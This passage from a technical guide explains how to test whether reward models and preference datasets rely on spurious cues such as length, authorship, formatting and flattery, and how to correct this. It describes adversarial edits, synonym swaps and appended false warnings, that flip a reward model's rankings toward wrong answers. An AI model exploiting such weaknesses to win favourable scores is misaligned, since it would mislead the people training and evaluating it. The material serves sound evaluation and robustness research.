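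The first baseline uses only length. Developers can count how often the longer response wins, but this misses some patterns. If chosen responses have 150 to 200 words and rejected ones are either much shorter or much longer, the longer response might win only half the time, even though length alone is enough to predict every label. Sorting lengths into about ten bands and fitting a weight for each would catch this. Whether longer or shorter responses win can also depend on the kind of prompt, as it does across RewardBench's categories, so developers should fit the baseline within each category too. A high score may be a false alarm if the criterion is thoroughness, since thorough answers are usually longer.

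Next come word counts. The baseline is a logistic regression on how often each word, word pair and punctuation mark appears. With more words than pairs, it can rank almost any training set perfectly, so it needs a penalty on large weights, and only its held-out accuracy matters. To find suspicious words, Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{class}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

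If a word appears in 300 chosen and 100 rejected responses, its PMI with "chosen" is $\log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41$. A word that appears only once, in a chosen response, gets 0.69 and would rank higher, though the association is probably a coincidence. Adding 100 to every count, as Gururangan and colleagues do, lowers the two values to 0.29 and 0.005. A word with high PMI isn't necessarily a spurious cue, since "please" should predict the label if the criterion is politeness.

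A third baseline uses only the first ten or twenty tokens of each response. It detects stock openings, and a high score means that the label can be predicted from the opening alone. Qi, Qiu and colleagues similarly found that reward models perform almost as well when their training responses are cut in half. The opening can still reflect real quality, as with refusals. Responses shorter than the limit also reveal their length, so developers should leave those pairs out.

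The fourth baseline is a linear classifier on frozen embeddings, meaning that training doesn't change the language model that produces them. Developers run each response through the model without the prompt, save the internal representation of the last token and fit a logistic regression to the differences between paired responses. Wang and colleagues used a linear classifier in *More is Less* to show how separable GPT-4o's answers were. Embeddings capture style that word counts miss, but they also capture meaning, so a high score could reflect real quality. The classifier's weights are hard to interpret.

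Developers can also use embeddings to predict a reward model's scores rather than the labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried this in *Poolwise* with four kinds of predictor on responses to many prompts. Response embeddings and simple text features explained 7% to 35% of the variation in the scores of six reward models. The rest could come from the prompt or from properties of the response that these predictors missed.

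The last baseline is a full reward model trained without prompts. It should have the same starting model, data and settings as the ordinary reward model, so that the prompt is the only difference. If both score 95%, training on the dataset does little to teach a model to use the prompt. The comparison is imperfect because many responses restate the question, which lets the baseline reconstruct part of the prompt.

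If this baseline succeeds, a simpler model can help explain why. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a logistic regression that predicts which hypotheses make a hypothesis-only model confident. Using single words and negation as features, it was right on more than 78% of new examples. The same method would show whether a response-only reward model's confident choices depend mostly on a few words.

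### Reading the results

A high score without the prompt is acceptable if the criterion can be judged from the response alone. A reader can recognise bad grammar or an insult without knowing the question, and a false statement about the world is false after any prompt. Poliak and colleagues similarly accept that a model can judge some hypotheses from knowledge of the world, but they don't extend this to statistical quirks of the dataset. Relevance and instruction following depend on how the response relates to the prompt, so a response-only baseline that does well on them must be using other cues.

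A low score is weaker evidence because it shows only that one kind of classifier, with limited data, didn't find a usable cue. If the chosen response has either a heading or a joke but never both, and the rejected one has both or neither, a linear classifier on those two features will do no better than chance, while a larger model could learn the pattern easily.

Deleting every pair that a baseline ranks correctly can also create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels, and they suggest balancing the cue across labels instead. Similarly, removing all pairs in which the longer response wins would leave a dataset in which the shorter one always wins.

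### How much information the prompt adds

Two baselines can have the same accuracy even if one is much more certain than the other. Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta proposed a finer measure in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022). It measures how much an input helps a particular family of models, $\mathcal{V}$, to predict a label. The first step is to find the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any model in the family can achieve:

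$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the correct label $Y$ after reading input $X$. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity when the models get an empty input. V-usable information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

In preference data, $Y$ can indicate which of two randomly ordered responses was chosen. Without any input, a model can do no better than give each response a 50% probability, so $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is 1 bit, and the prompt and responses together can supply at most 1 bit per pair. Encrypting the text wouldn't change the ordinary mutual information, which doesn't depend on what model reads the text. But it would reduce the V-usable information to about zero, because no model in the family could use the encrypted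 text.

The pointwise version applies to a single example. It compares a model $f$ trained on the input with a model $f_\varnothing$ trained on empty inputs:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 f[x](y) - \log_2 f_\varnothing[\varnothing](y)$$

To measure what the prompt adds, one replaces the empty-input model with the response-only one. The extra information is then $\log_2$ of the full model's probability for the correct label divided by the response-only model's. Take four invented held-out pairs:

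| Pair | Response-only probability | Full-model probability | Information from the responses (bits) | Extra from the prompt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 1.58 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.68 |

The responses supply 0.15 bits per pair on average, and the prompt adds 0.68, for a total of 0.83. In pair 1, the responses alone reveal the label, so the prompt adds almost nothing. In pair 4, the responses alone favour the wrong answer, and adding the prompt corrects it.

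The averages only estimate the true quantities, because training may not find the best model in the family. They are also sensitive to overconfidence. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.001 loses about 10 bits on that pair, which lowers the average over 100 pairs by about 0.1 bits.

A value near zero for the prompt means that a model doesn't need it to predict the labels. If a cue reveals every label, the prompt adds nothing, even on pairs that a careful reader would judge by comparing the response with the question. A reward model trained on prompts and responses might still use the prompt, so one has to test that model to find out.

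### Splitting a reward into two parts

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, on two datasets used in its training, replacing each pair's prompt with other prompts from the same dataset. The reward margins stayed centred near their original values, so the model was apparently ranking many pairs by properties of the responses alone.

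They then took the margin $m(x)$ that a pair of responses gets under prompt $x$ and divided it into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

$$m(x) = m_{\text{related}}(x) + m_{\text{free}}$$

An obvious choice for $m_{\text{free}}$ would be the average margin over many prompts, but a few extreme values can dominate an average. Mao and colleagues give an example in which one response leads by a million on 0.1% of prompts and trails by 1 on all the others. Its average reward is far higher, although it loses almost every time. They therefore average preference probabilities, and define the prompt-free part as the number that makes the remainder neutral:

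$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(m(x) - m_{\text{free}}\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The left side falls as $m_{\text{free}}$ rises, so a binary search finds the solution without a second reward model. Mao and colleagues use information theory to justify the equation. They prove that, at its solution, the preference implied by the prompt-related part shares no information with the model's average preference over prompts and is otherwise as informative as possible.

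The expectation weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced those two responses. If the language model that wrote them is available, its probabilities supply the weights. Otherwise, the method gives the pair's own prompt a fixed weight and divides the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. With just one other prompt, the split looks like this:

| Margin under own prompt | Margin under the other prompt | Weight on own prompt | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
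|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −3 | 50% | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | −3 | 90% | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The last two rows have the same margins, but the prompt-free part is zero in the first and nearly the whole margin in the second. If all the weight were on the pair's own prompt, the entire margin would count as prompt-free. The size of the prompt-free part therefore can't be interpreted without the weights. This matters most for detailed responses, which could hardly have come from any other prompt.

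Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training pairs. At each step they calculate the prompt-free part for a batch, train on the pairs where it is small or negative, and return the others to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. When the prompt-free part is negative, the model's general preference favours the wrong response, so these pairs resemble cue-reversed pairs.

They tested this on two artificial datasets built from SHP, using a one-billion-parameter reward model. In the first, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. The average score on RewardBench rose from 50.6% with ordinary training to 55.8% with the method. Accuracy on Chat Hard rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, and both figures are close to what always picking the longer response would score there. The method may therefore have weakened the length preference less than one would infer from the average.

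The second dataset adds to the original SHP pairs a copy of half of them, with the labels reversed and a sentence in each copied prompt asking for a response that is as long or as short as possible, whichever makes the new label correct. A model that ignores prompts would see the same pair of responses with opposite labels. Ordinary training on this dataset gave 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 51.6% for the selection method and 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone.

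On ordinary data, they compared the method with standard training and with RRM, an earlier approach that adds artificially constructed pairs:

| Test | Standard | RRM | Selection by prompt-free part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama-3-8B | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| RewardBench, Mistral-7B | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| AlpacaEval 2 after DPO, length-controlled | 30.5% | 39.5% | 40.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, best of 32 responses, length-controlled | 35.8% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

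These gains over standard training are large, but the advantage over RRM after DPO is small. The method needs some pairs whose prompt-free part is small or negative, and a trivially separable dataset may not contain any.

Mao and colleagues don't apply the split to DPO models, because implicit rewards can become very unstable when the response is unrelated to the prompt.

### Reward models that recognise the right prompt

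Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models often do use the prompt, although the swapped-prompt result might suggest otherwise. They scored human-rated responses from the HelpSteer2 dataset with the correct prompt and with four random wrong ones. For seven reward models, the correct prompt gave the highest score for 88% to 99% of responses, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and still by 1.1 to 2.6 when it asked for something related.

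They also checked whether the original prompts scored higher regardless of the response. When a fixed polite sentence replaced every response, the original prompt outscored all four random ones about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. The models' scores therefore depended on the match between prompt and response.

Both results can hold for the same model. Suppose it scores the chosen response 5 and the rejected one 3 with their own prompt, and 1 and −1 with a wrong prompt. Each response scores 4 points lower with the wrong prompt, so the scores distinguish the two prompts perfectly, but the margin between the responses is 2 with either prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that tests based on margins cancel any shift that the two responses share. Both responses in an ordinary pair usually address the prompt, so distinguishing the right prompt from a wrong one doesn't help to rank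 them.

Preference accuracy depends only on margins, so a model that does well on prompt matching may still rely on a cue. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how strongly a model responds to prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models with three losses. Held-out accuracy was between 74.5% and 75.3% for all three, but a wrong prompt lowered the scores by about 2.8 standard deviations with one loss and about 2.0 with the other two.

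### Automatic search for simple rules

The baselines so far measure accuracy, but developers also want to know which features are responsible for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for these features. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as whether a response has more than 300 words. A second language model checks that the code matches its description, and the program merges near-duplicates.

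The program then runs every rule on the data and uses an odds ratio to measure how strongly each one is associated with the labels. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. If chosen responses outnumber rejected ones 3 to 1 where the rule is true, and are outnumbered 3 to 1 where it is false, the odds ratio is 9. To limit coincidences, a rule must pass a significance test that accounts for the number of rules tried, then pass again on separate data with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.

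Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on each domain of RewardBench 2. The table gives the top rule they list for each. Precision is the share of matching responses that have the label the rule points to:

| Domain | Rules found | Top rule listed | Label | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 61 | Prompt involves personal information and response contains a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
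| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Ties | 195 | Bulleted list with fewer than ten words | Chosen | 4.4 | 56% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headings | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |
| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | – | – | – |

The paper's main text attributes the odds ratio of 161 to apologetic refusals, but its detailed list shows that the rule also depends on the prompt. Apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5 and a precision of 89%. The exact value of 161 means little because a rule with no exceptions has an infinite odds ratio unless one applies a small correction. The value therefore depends on the correction and on how many responses matched.

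The Safety result is not necessarily a flaw either. The correct response in that domain is a refusal, so a rule that detects refusals comes close to detecting the intended criterion.

The result for Focus is more worrying, because nine of the ten strongest rules use only the response, even though this domain should require the prompt. These rules include length, bullet points, bold text and the phrase "In summary", which supports the suspicion that high Focus scores partly reflect style. Each rule is fairly weak by itself. About 75% of responses are rejected anyway, and the length rule raises that only to 82%.

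Some rules are accidents of the dataset. In Ties, responses that named a Hogwarts house tended to be correct, probably because one question had all four houses as its answers. In precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate rules passed, but Ravuru and Srivastava caution that the domain may still contain patterns their rules can't express, such as a writer's general style.

They didn't test whether any reward model used these rules. Their experiments on other tasks show that a model may not use a rule even if it predicts the labels. Of ten rules that predicted labels in MultiNLI, the language model BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. The rule with the highest odds ratio had no measurable effect on either model, though that test used only 27 examples. For film reviews, words such as "excellent" predicted the label strongly, but replacing them while keeping the reviewer's opinion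 hardly changed BERT's predictions. These words express the opinion that the task measures, and BERT could recognise that opinion without them.

### The honesty dataset without its prompts

Suppose the team with the honesty dataset trains all five baselines on its 1,800 training pairs, plus a version of the word-count baseline that uses only punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". These are invented results for the 200 held-out pairs:

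| What the model reads | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Length | 58% |
| Word counts | 98% |
| Punctuation and function words | 96% |
| First ten words | 93% |
| Frozen embeddings of the responses | 100% |
| Whole responses, no prompt | 100% |
| Responses and prompt (the original reward model) | 100% |

Length is at most a minor cue. The 98% for word counts could be innocent, since flattering responses will contain "amazing" more often and candid ones will mention missing customers. The third row is harder to excuse. Commas and the word "of" have little to do with honesty, so this baseline has probably learned to tell model A's prose from model B's. (The team should leave out "but" and "not", because criticism depends on them.)

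Telling whether "This plan is excellent" is honest or flattery requires reading the plan. If a baseline that sees only the whole responses is always right, the dataset never requires this judgement. The labels may be predictable from authorship, or the users' work may be so uniformly flawed that the more critical response is always the honest one. In the second case, a reward model could learn to prefer criticism whether or not the work deserves it.

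The information measure leads to the same conclusion. If the response-only model typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the full model gives it 0.995, the prompt adds 0.007 bits of information per pair.

These results describe the dataset, not the reward model, which may still have learned about honesty. Swapping the prompts wouldn't show whether it did, because candour and A's punctuation are both in the response, so the margin would stay steady whichever one the model relied on. The team could follow Gururangan and colleagues and test the reward model only on pairs that a baseline gets wrong, but that leaves just four pairs with the word-count baseline and none with the whole-response baseline. To find out what the reward model learned, the team needs new pairs in which the honest response is in B's style.

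## Tests that alter the pair

Response-only baselines measure a property of the dataset, so they cannot show whether a reward model uses a particular cue. To test that, researchers change the cue, keep everything else as constant as they can, and measure whether the model's scores change.

### Why a correlation doesn't settle it

Suppose the honesty team averages its reward model's scores and finds that A's responses score 8 points higher than B's. Because A wrote every candid response, the gap could come from a model that prefers A's style or from one that scores only honesty.

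Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call such a comparison the naive estimate. They want the average treatment effect instead, a quantity from the statistics of experiments:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are two versions of one response that differ only in whether they have a given attribute. A dataset contains only one version, so a language model has to write the other.

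The rewriting model usually changes more than the intended attribute. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos even when its instructions don't mention them. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, first to switch the attribute and then to switch it back, and compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels out.

One test used an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. Typos were added only to the reviews that did. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which no longer started with a vowel, scored −5.6. The second rewrite started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would give an initial vowel an effect of −2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across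 the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the share of typos rose, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The double-rewrite method gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the naive comparison did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That seems too strong, because RM-Bench also uses rewritten responses, and many reward models score below 50% there when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. The double-rewrite method also relies on unwanted changes being the same in both directions of rewriting, which is doubtful for length. Lengthening a response adds material, and if that material is padding, a model that rewards length but penalises padding could look neutral.

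### Removing the cue from one response

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, measure how far a pair's margin moves when they neutralise surface features of the chosen response, such as its formatting, wordiness or tone. They leave the prompt and the rejected response unchanged. For rewrite $k$ of pair $i$, they compute

$$\Delta_{i,k} = \big|m_i - m^{\mathrm{cf}}_{i,k}\big|, \qquad F_{i,k} = \mathbb{1}\big[m^{\mathrm{cf}}_{i,k} < 0\big]$$

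where $m_i$ is the original margin and $m^{\mathrm{cf}}_{i,k}$ is the margin after the rewrite ("cf" stands for counterfactual). $F$ is 1 if the rejected response now scores higher and 0 if not. The pair's sensitivity score combines the averages over its $K_i$ usable rewrites, with a constant $\mu$ that sets how much a flip counts:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}\Delta_{i,k} + \mu\,\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{k}F_{i,k}$$

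If the chosen response scores 6 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 4. Three rewrites of the chosen response that score 5, 3 and 1 reduce the margin to 3, 1 and −1. The average drop is 3 and the flip rate is one third, so $s_i$ is 3.33 if $\mu$ is 1.

These formulas need small adjustments to test a finished model. $F$ is also 1 for a pair that the model already ranked wrongly, so the flip rate should cover only pairs with a positive original margin. The sign of the margin change is worth keeping, because removing a cue that the model relies on should lower the margin. To compare models, developers should divide the change by the median margin, as in the histograms of margins.

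The harder problem is that a rewrite can change quality as well as the cue. If removing the numbered steps makes a recipe hard to follow, a good reward model should lower its score. Liu and colleagues rewrite with fixed rules instead of letting a language model rewrite freely, discard rewrites that stray too far from the original, and require rewrites of maths and code to keep elements such as numbers. They acknowledge that some rewrites may still lose useful content or leave part of the cue in place. Blind human comparisons of the two versions would help catch lost content. A placebo rewrite, which changes about as many words but keeps the cue, would show how much of the margin change comes from rewriting itself. Altering only the chosen response misses cues in the rejected one, such as exclamation marks in the flattering responses.

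DynaCF uses the scores to give sensitive pairs less weight during training. On a reward model built from Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons from 41.3% to 50.0% and on its normal ones from 74.4% to 78.2%, while accuracy on easy ones barely changed. But when Liu and colleagues computed the scores only once, before training, hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Sensitivity therefore depends on the model's current state as well as on the pair, which is another reason inspecting the data can't establish what a model uses.

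This reweighting would do little for a trivially separable dataset. If every pair contains the same cue, every pair gets roughly the same lower weight, and training moves in the same direction more slowly.

### Saying the same thing in other words

Paraphrase tests change the wording, keep the meaning, and measure how much accuracy drops, so they don't require a suspected cue. Wu and colleagues built reWordBench by applying 28 such transformations to RewardBench. Some follow a template, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural variation, with typos, paraphrases by Llama-3-70B, or five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. A few target one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Most transformations change both responses in the same way, so any loss of style should affect them equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

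All ten leading reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the pairs were transformed, in many cases falling below 50%. Among the seven that output a plain score, the most accurate model on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations.

In every RewardBench maths pair, the chosen solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the rejected solution puts it under an "# Answer" heading, so a rule that checks only for the box would score 100%. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. At least 22% of the rankings must therefore have depended on the format. The 73% doesn't measure mathematical judgement alone, because the swap left other cues, including length, in place.

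Checking that a transformation preserves meaning is difficult. For back-translation and a few other methods, Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between embeddings of the old and new text. That should catch large changes of subject, but changing one digit can make a solution wrong while barely affecting the similarity. For maths, it is safer to check the final answers as well.

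A model can pass a paraphrase test and still rely on a cue such as length. A paraphrase of a long response is usually still long, so a model that favors longer responses can rank the pair the same way before and after. The test is better at detecting reliance on authorship if one language model paraphrases both responses, because it will probably erase many of the habits that distinguished their authors.

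*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests the worst case, calling a reward model unstable on a pair if any change can reverse the model's ranking without altering the substance of the responses or the human preference. One of its methods finds the words the reward is most sensitive to, uses GPT-4o to replace them with near-synonyms, and repeats this until the ranking flips. Such a flip proves that a weakness exists, but not that ordinary text often triggers it. The flip rate under random paraphrases is the better estimate of everyday reliability.

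Another method in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* appends a warning that the response "may be harmful or misleading" to the correct answer and a reassurance to the wrong one. In one example, the reward model then prefers the wrong date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence. The test relies on people still preferring the correct answer. They probably would here, but a false warning does make an answer worse, so human raters should confirm it. In the same paper, a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, made it easier to detect inputs that had flipped a ranking. Suppressing the features that were unusually active on these inputs restored many of the correct rankings without retraining.

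Wu and colleagues tried to fix the problem in training, by penalising a reward model when a response and its paraphrase get different scores. These are the results before and after the reWordBench transformations:

| RewardBench section | Standard, original | Standard, transformed | With penalty, original | With penalty, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
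| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

In three sections, the penalty lowered accuracy on the original pairs and raised it on the transformed ones, as one would expect if part of the original score came from brittle features. In Safety, both figures fell but the gap between them still narrowed, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean a better model.

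### Cue-neutral and cue-reversed pairs

Developers can also build new test pairs in which the suspected cue is the same in both responses or favors the worse one. If the cue is which model wrote the response, the first kind of pair has two responses from one model, such as a correct and an incorrect solution. In the second kind, the model that usually supplied the rejected responses writes the better one. Developers can then compare accuracy on each set with accuracy on the original pairs. RM-Bench applies the same idea to style.

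People should first confirm that the chosen response is still better by the intended criterion. If they agree with only 85% of the new labels, a reward model that scores 85% hasn't failed. If the edits changed the cue as intended, the response-only baselines from the original dataset should score about 50% on cue-neutral pairs and close to 0% on cue-reversed ones. If a baseline that reads only punctuation and function words still scores 80% on supposedly neutral pairs, the edits haven't removed the cue.

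A model's preference for a surface feature can be partly legitimate, because people often prefer well-organised answers too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) therefore compares models' preferences with people's on length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. It reports that models favoured these features and were poorly calibrated to human preferences, and that further training on contrasting synthetic examples reduced the mismatch. Because the responses were altered artificially and the queries were single questions in English, the size of the mismatch in ordinary conversation is uncertain.

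### New prompts, topics and sources

Collecting new data takes less design than altering existing pairs. Ye and colleagues treat a sharp drop in accuracy on new data as the sign of a shortcut, provided that the genuine features keep the same distribution and only the cue stops correlating with the label. Without that condition, accuracy could fall because the new pairs are harder. One check is to train a second reward model on part of the new data. If it scores 95% on the rest and the original model scores 60%, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the drop, although the second model may be relying on another cue in the new data.

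A high score on new data means little if the cue is still there. What it rules out depends on what changed:

| Change from the honesty dataset | What a high score makes unlikely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts on the same topics | Memorised prompts | Authorship |
| New topics, such as song lyrics | Vocabulary tied to poems and business plans | Authorship |
| Two other language models, same instructions | Habits peculiar to A and B | Habits that the instructions produce in most models |
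| Responses written by people | Habits of language models | Length or tone that goes with candour in people too |

The third row is a real concern, since different language models share some writing habits.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models write an explanation before giving a verdict, which makes another kind of test possible. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, count how often a verdict is correct but its explanation misses the reason for the label. They call this spurious correctness:

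$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with an unsound explanation}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. It combined the annotators' comments for HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human feedback, and explained the known label for benchmarks with only labels. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the reward model's explanation mentioned them. For example, if the decisive point is a calculation error, an explanation that mentions only bullet points fails.

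On HelpSteer3, two models with nearly equal accuracy gave very different results:

| Model | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Correct with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |

The gap between the models is more informative than either rate because the same judge compared both models with the same references. An explanation can fail because it gives a valid reason that differs from the reference, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it was compared with references it had written itself.

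In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how training affects these explanations. Their model lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as decorative formatting. It turns the material differences into criteria and then judges the responses. When reinforcement learning rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%. When the reward also required the differences to match reference evidence, accuracy reached 77.7% and spurious correctness fell to 4.6%.

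That last drop is partly automatic, because the training rewarded something close to what the test measures. Benchmark scores give independent support. Training on verdicts alone raised Chen and colleagues' model from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but lowered it from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench, where style cues often favor the wrong response. The side effect doesn't always occur. In similar training by Lai and colleagues, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model but fell slightly for an 8-billion-parameter one.

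### Repairs that double as tests

If a repair that targets one cue changes accuracy in the way the cue predicts, that is further evidence that the model was using it. The most direct repair adds ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in the cue. A model that uses only the criterion would give it a margin of zero, so any other margin measures reliance on the cue. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, average the squared margins over a separate set of $N$ ties:

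$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

In training, each response in a tie counts as the winner half the time, which gives the loss

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of zero, and its gradient with respect to the margin $m$ is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$. The gradient is about twice as large for a tie with a margin of 4 as for one with a margin of 1, and it is zero for a tie with no margin. Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest margins, and report that this reduces reliance on cues as much as random selection does, with fewer ties.

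Adding ties can help where adding more data of the same kind can't, because ties contradict the cue. Late in training in the two-feature example, a tie whose responses differ in the cue as much as the training pairs do would have a margin of 9 and would strongly reduce the model's reliance on the cue. The theory behind the selection rule assumes that the DPO loss has a finite minimum. It doesn't have one on separable data, so the rule is less certain there than the basic idea of using ties. The ties must also be genuine. If a rewrite removes useful detail along with the cue, labeling the two versions equal teaches the model to ignore that detail.

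PRISM, the method from Ye and colleagues, works through the loss. Besides penalising correlation between rewards and named cues, it replaces the margin $m$ in the Bradley-Terry loss with $m - \lambda K$, where $\lambda$ is a constant and

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \Phi_j(x,y^+) - \Phi_j(x,y^-)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

$\Phi_j$ measures cue $j$, the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how large a difference counts. $K$ is 1 when the two responses match on every cue and close to 0 when they differ widely. Subtracting $K$ makes matched pairs look less well learned, so they get larger updates. If accuracy then improves on data without the cue, that is evidence that the cue had kept the model from learning something useful. In a trivially separable dataset, few pairs match on the cue, so this term has little effect.

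*Patterning in Practice* starts from the behaviour that needs to change. Wang and colleagues estimate each training pair's susceptibility, which is how much the loss on a set of test pairs would respond to extra weight on that training pair:

$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on a set of hard comparisons, such as RM-Bench's, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If $\chi_j$ is negative, giving pair $j$ more weight in training should lower the loss on hard comparisons. Wang and colleagues use these estimates to calculate the training weights described earlier, which raised accuracy on hard comparisons but lowered it on easy ones.

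The weights tended to be lower where the chosen response was longer, so they also tried weights based on length alone. A single run of each gave these accuracies:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Susceptibility weights | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

With length-only weights, the model gained 30 points on hard comparisons and lost 41 on easy ones. Reweighting the training data by length was enough to reverse the style bias, strong evidence that length matters to this model. But the result isn't a fair trial of length correction. Wang and colleagues didn't tune the strength of the correction, and a negative weight in their method swaps the labels. By their formula, that happened to pairs whose chosen response was longer than usual by about 0.4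 to 1 standard deviations. The model therefore learned from many deliberately reversed labels, and a milder correction might have done much better.

Wang and colleagues found that the susceptibility weights lowered accuracy on easy comparisons by 44.1 points for harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. They suspected the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favour of an answer at least twice as long. When they set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on hard comparisons remained. Because they intervened on the training set, this result links the drop to those pairs more firmly than a correlation could.

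### The honesty dataset with its authors swapped

The honesty team can build all the pairs it needs by having both models write both kinds of response to each new prompt. Suppose the reward model gives these invented scores for one prompt:

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Model B | −1.5 | −3.0 |

The original kind of pair, A's candid response against B's flattering one, has a margin of 8. With one author for both responses, the margin is 1.5 for A and 1.5 for B. With the authors swapped, B's candid response trails A's flattering one by 5. The two candid responses form a tie on honesty, with a margin of 6.5. Candour is therefore worth 1.5 points to this model and A's authorship 6.5. (If the two effects didn't simply add up, the same-author margins would differ between A and B.)

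The team repeats this for 200 prompts. Human raters confirm that the candid responses are honest, and the authorship baselines score about 50% on the same-author pairs and near 0% on the swapped ones. The reward model's accuracies could then follow any of these patterns:

| Original pairs | Same author | Authors swapped | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 97% | The model doesn't need authorship to rank the pairs |
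| 100% | 96% | 4% | It has learned something that goes with candour, but authorship outweighs it |
| 100% | 51% | 2% | Authorship explains essentially the whole score |
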